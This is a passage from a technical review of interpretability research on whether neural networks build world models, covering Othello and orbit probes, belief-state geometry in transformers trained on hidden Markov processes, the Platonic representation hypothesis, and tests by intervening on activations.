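After ordinary training, every network's most probable next token was legal in all the lattice sequences and in more than 99% of the Othello positions. The lattice test is weak, because "stay" is always legal and a model that always predicted it would pass. The contrast with the modest scores in the table is more striking for Othello.

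Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were more likely to confuse two states if the same moves were legal in both. For the Othello transformer, D was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When they retrained a network to draw the board, the board it drew was often wrong but still had the right legal moves. They suggest that the networks track just enough of the board to find the legal moves.

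That can't be the whole explanation if the predictions are accurate over many steps. The second and third positions of the lattice allow the same next moves, but a walker can go left twice only from the third, so a good predictor has to distinguish them. The scores are therefore evidence about which distinctions a network relies on in a new task. The network may make finer distinctions when it predicts the original sequences.

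The table's Othello results are puzzling because the untrained transformer scored as well as the trained one or better on both measures, even though training on games made the transformer much better at learning real facts about the board. After further training to predict which player had more tiles, the transformer trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had never seen a game. The probe's random labels may explain this mismatch, because they don't depend on the similarities between boards. The scores also depend on the number of examples. Increasing it from 10 to 500 raised the trained transformer's D on Othello from 0.36 to 0.85 and lowered its R from 0.86 to 0.58.

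Vafa and colleagues adapted the probe to the orbits by defining the state as masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones. This result agrees with the force tests, but all of these tests involve retraining the network before examining it.

### Whether retraining destroys the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that retraining a network to find out what it has learned may damage what it learned. They therefore leave the trained network unchanged and fit only a linear readout, a fixed weighted sum of the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally). If the readout matches a physical quantity in new simulations with different conditions, the network must have made that quantity easy to extract.

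In orbits and simulated fluids, such readouts recovered physical quantities, including the inverse-square pattern of gravity, with correlations above 0.9 in the better cases. With methods that retrain the network, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. In a repeat of the orbit experiment, retraining made the network's deeper layers rely less on speed and distance and more on quantities that stay constant during an orbit, such as mass. That fits the strange formulas from the original experiment, since three of the five contain a mass and no distance.

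Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. In one fluid simulation, the readout yielded the formula E ≈ 1.48 × P for energy and pressure, close to the correct E = 1.5 × P. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the network only had to preserve it for the readout.

Internò and colleagues conclude that the orbit network had learned the physics and then lost it. Their result is compatible with a narrower reading of the original experiment, in which the network contained information about the force but, unlike a physicist who understood Newton's law, did not use it when it had to learn a task about forces from few examples.

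### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the design of the network. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and each token's internal code was random at first, so the network had to learn from data that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. In the published network, a linear readout from these codes accounted for 86% of the variation in position (R² = 0.86). Liu and colleagues call this poor map of position a deal breaker, since computing the force requires an accurate distance. A poor map could make distances hard to use in a new task, but "deal breaker" is too strong, because every token still has its own code and the network predicted positions almost perfectly.

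They made three changes, which they tested on simulated orbits of a single planet:

- The network received the coordinates as plain numbers. This removed the need to learn a map, but small errors built up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away.
- They added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best networks with tokens, whatever the amount of data.
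- They varied how many earlier positions the network could use.

The number of positions the network could use determined which quantities linear readouts recovered best. With 100 positions, the readouts recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The paper calls the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

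Two positions favor the force because of how motion works. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term is the effect of gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration to predict well, but one given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse through them and follow the curve.

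Training on the same kind of data produced both accounts, so the Keplerian network's failure to learn the force was not due to a lack of information in the data. More orbits would not have favored Newton's account either, because both accounts imply the same orbits for one planet and one sun. Comparing prediction errors would not have identified the network with the more accurate force, because the Keplerian network predicted better. Its longer context let it fit a curve to many points, which reduces the effect of errors in any one of them.

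The remedy depended on already knowing that two positions are enough to predict the next one, which was true here because every simulated sun had the same mass. In the original data, the star's mass ranged from half to five times the sun's, and two positions don't reveal it, so a network limited to two positions would have predicted those orbits badly. The readout is also less impressive for the force than for the ellipse. By the formula above, the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one, so an accurate prediction nearly guarantees that a linear readout can find it. Liu and colleagues didn't test for the force by training the network further, so their result doesn't show that the Newtonian network would pass the test that the original network failed.

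### Belief states in a three-state process

A hidden Markov model allows a more exact check, because theory specifies what an ideal predictor must track. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the mess3 machine, which has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. At each step, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05, and then prints a letter. State 1 prints A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favors B and state 3 favors C in the same way.

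Before seeing any letters, an observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. After an A, the probabilities are 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If a B follows, they become about 36%, 59% and 5%. Seeing B and then A instead swaps the first two figures. Each history leads to its own belief state, a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the belief states for all histories produces a fractal, a pattern of triangles within triangles.

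The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next letter from at most ten earlier ones. They gave it no information about states or beliefs. They then ran every possible sequence through the trained network and recorded the 64 numbers in its residual stream, the running list of values that each layer reads and adds to. For each sequence they also calculated the correct belief state. If a is the list of 64 numbers and b is the list of three probabilities, the regression finds the weights W and constants c that minimize

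Σ |b − (W × a + c)|²

over all the sequences. When they plotted W × a + c, the fractal appeared. The result was similar when they fitted the weights on 20% of the data and tested them on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the fitted points collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the regression had not simply forced the activations into the expected shape. The fractal also emerged gradually during training as the network's predictions improved.

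The main objection is that in this process, the belief state is equivalent to the prediction. The probability of each letter depends only on the belief in the matching state. For example,

P(next letter is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × b₁

where b₁ is the probability of state 1. Anyone who has the right probabilities for the next letter can calculate the belief state from them. The fractal could therefore appear in any network that predicts well, whether or not it represents hidden states separately.

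For this reason, a second experiment in the same paper is more informative. The process prints two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor has to remember it to predict the third. Many of the 36 belief states therefore give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The network had therefore kept distinctions that affect only later predictions. However, no single layer contained all of these distinctions. The regression worked only on the activations of all layers together, which also gave it more numbers to fit with.

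A model can predict well without representing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts this second process perfectly, even though its belief states can't be read linearly. The linear representations found in trained networks are therefore an experimental finding about training.

### Later work on belief states

An observer updates a belief state one letter at a time, each time starting from the previous one. A transformer's attention mechanism, which gathers information from earlier positions, works on all of them at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how networks with a single layer get around this. They found that attention treats each earlier letter as separate evidence and adds up the results:

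estimate = starting belief + Σ (belief given one letter alone − starting belief)

The sum runs over the letters so far, and older letters count for less. In the process described above, the history AB gives 51%, 63% and −14%, which can't be probabilities because one is negative. The intermediate activations form a different fractal from the belief states, and the next part of the network converts it into approximately the belief states' fractal. This is stronger evidence than the regression alone, because the theory also predicted the attention weights and the intermediate pattern.

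Small networks trained on one process might have little in common with large language models, so *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available language models without training them further. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model. The researchers used 40 such processes on which the models predicted well. They designed 30 of these for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and leveled off. At the best layer, linear readouts recovered the belief states from activations later in the prompt with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

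The models' predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, typically predicted about as accurately as an ideal predictor that remembers only the last three to five letters. Its activations seem to contain more information about the hidden state than its predictions reflect. Readouts for one process also worked better on related processes than the theory predicts. Balcells and colleagues attribute this to some information in the activations that isn't specific to one process.

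*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) suggests that belief states need not have a flat geometry. In the experiment, a language model read numbers drawn from one distribution and then from another. After the switch, its estimate of the average adapted quickly, while its estimate of the spread increased and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value. The paper reports that the corresponding activations lie on a curved surface that linear methods may not describe well.

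### Beliefs about which machine?

None of these experiments shows that a network has identified the machine that generated its data. The researchers chose which machine's belief states to look for, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many other machines would have generated the same data.

The machine with states A and B prints a 0 half the time when it is in state B and never when it is in state A, so the probability of state B is always twice the probability that the next symbol is 0. An investigator who uses regression to look for the probability of state B inside a good predictor will therefore find it. But the regression would have worked just as well if the training data had come from the machine that keeps a count, which has no state B.

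Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the smallest machine that can generate the process. That would narrow down the form of the representation, but the smallest machine is not necessarily the one that generated the data.

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on the behavior of agents that respond to each other's actions. With two agents, the activations contained a separate set of beliefs about each, which readouts recovered with an R² of at least 0.992. For three agents in one of its experiments, separate beliefs require 24 numbers, whereas a single belief about all three together can require 728. The trained networks used about as much space as separate beliefs need.

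Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other, so a network with two sets of beliefs has not necessarily discovered two agents. Some processes allow several such descriptions, and nobody knows which one a network will learn. Separate beliefs show that the two-agent description is an efficient way to predict the data. In this experiment the description was also true, because the researchers had built two agents into the process.

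### Do different models converge on the same reality?

If many different networks arrived at the same representation, that might be evidence that they had all found the structure of the world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging in this way. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that visible things are shadows of a more fundamental reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that images and text are projections of the same world, and that models of both converge on the world's statistical structure as they grow and improve.

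Researchers can compare how an image model and a language model represent the same things by giving photographs to the first and their captions to the second. For each photograph, they list the other photographs that the image model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption with the language model, then count the items that appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap was greater for more capable language models, but reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

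Later work questioned whether such increases are real. Bigger models have longer lists of activations and more layers, and a researcher who reports the best match among all layers has more chances to find a good one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by measuring how similar two models appear when their items are randomly mismatched. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the upward trend then disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items, but the trend remained for measures based on nearest neighbors. The models increasingly agreed about which items are neighbors, but not about how far apart they are.

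In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that studies reach different conclusions because they test for different kinds of agreement between models. Some kinds are stricter than others, so the same models can pass one test and fail another. They support this with experiments on dozens of image and language models and thousands of smaller training runs. The training method and objective also affected which kinds of agreement independently trained models reliably reached.

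The evidence now supports a hypothesis weaker than the original, namely that better models increasingly agree on which things are similar. Even complete agreement would not reliably show that the models are right. For example, two networks trained on planetary orbits with long contexts would probably both represent ellipses, but neither would represent the gravitational force accurately. Image and language models are also both shaped by people's choices about what to photograph and how to describe it. If people leave the same things out of photographs and descriptions, the models may agree because both lack them.

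### Readable variables and variables in use

A successful linear readout shows that a network's activations contain information in an easily accessible form, but the network may not use that information. For example, a network that receives the date with each harbor report might carry the date through every layer without it affecting the predictions, and a readout would still recover the date perfectly.

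Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is a useful first check, because some information from the input survives even random processing. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) includes this check in its tests on known hidden processes. It also requires that the states found in a network follow each other correctly on new data, and that changing the network's state changes its predictions as expected.

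The last requirement calls for an intervention on the network. Researchers replace the part of the activations that encodes a belief state with the values for a different one, and then check the prediction. When Ehrlich and colleagues used the belief state from another sequence, the network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one that the new belief implies. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, but the method did not work for every process. Balcells and colleagues found that the language models' predictions stayed about as accurate after the appropriate belief state was written in, but became much worse after an unrelated one was.

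These results are good evidence that the networks use the information, but weaker evidence that it functions as a belief about hidden states. In the three-state process, changing the belief state also changes the next-letter probabilities, so the intervention might just overwrite the prediction. A more demanding test would use two belief states that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for a later one, as in the process with two random bits. If a network uses its belief state, replacing one state with the other should change only the later prediction.

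A network may also use a variable for one task but not for another. The orbit network could have used something close to the force to predict positions and still failed to use it when learning about forces. Intervening on its activations during orbit prediction would reveal only how it predicts positions, so such tests can't replace tests of how a network learns new tasks.
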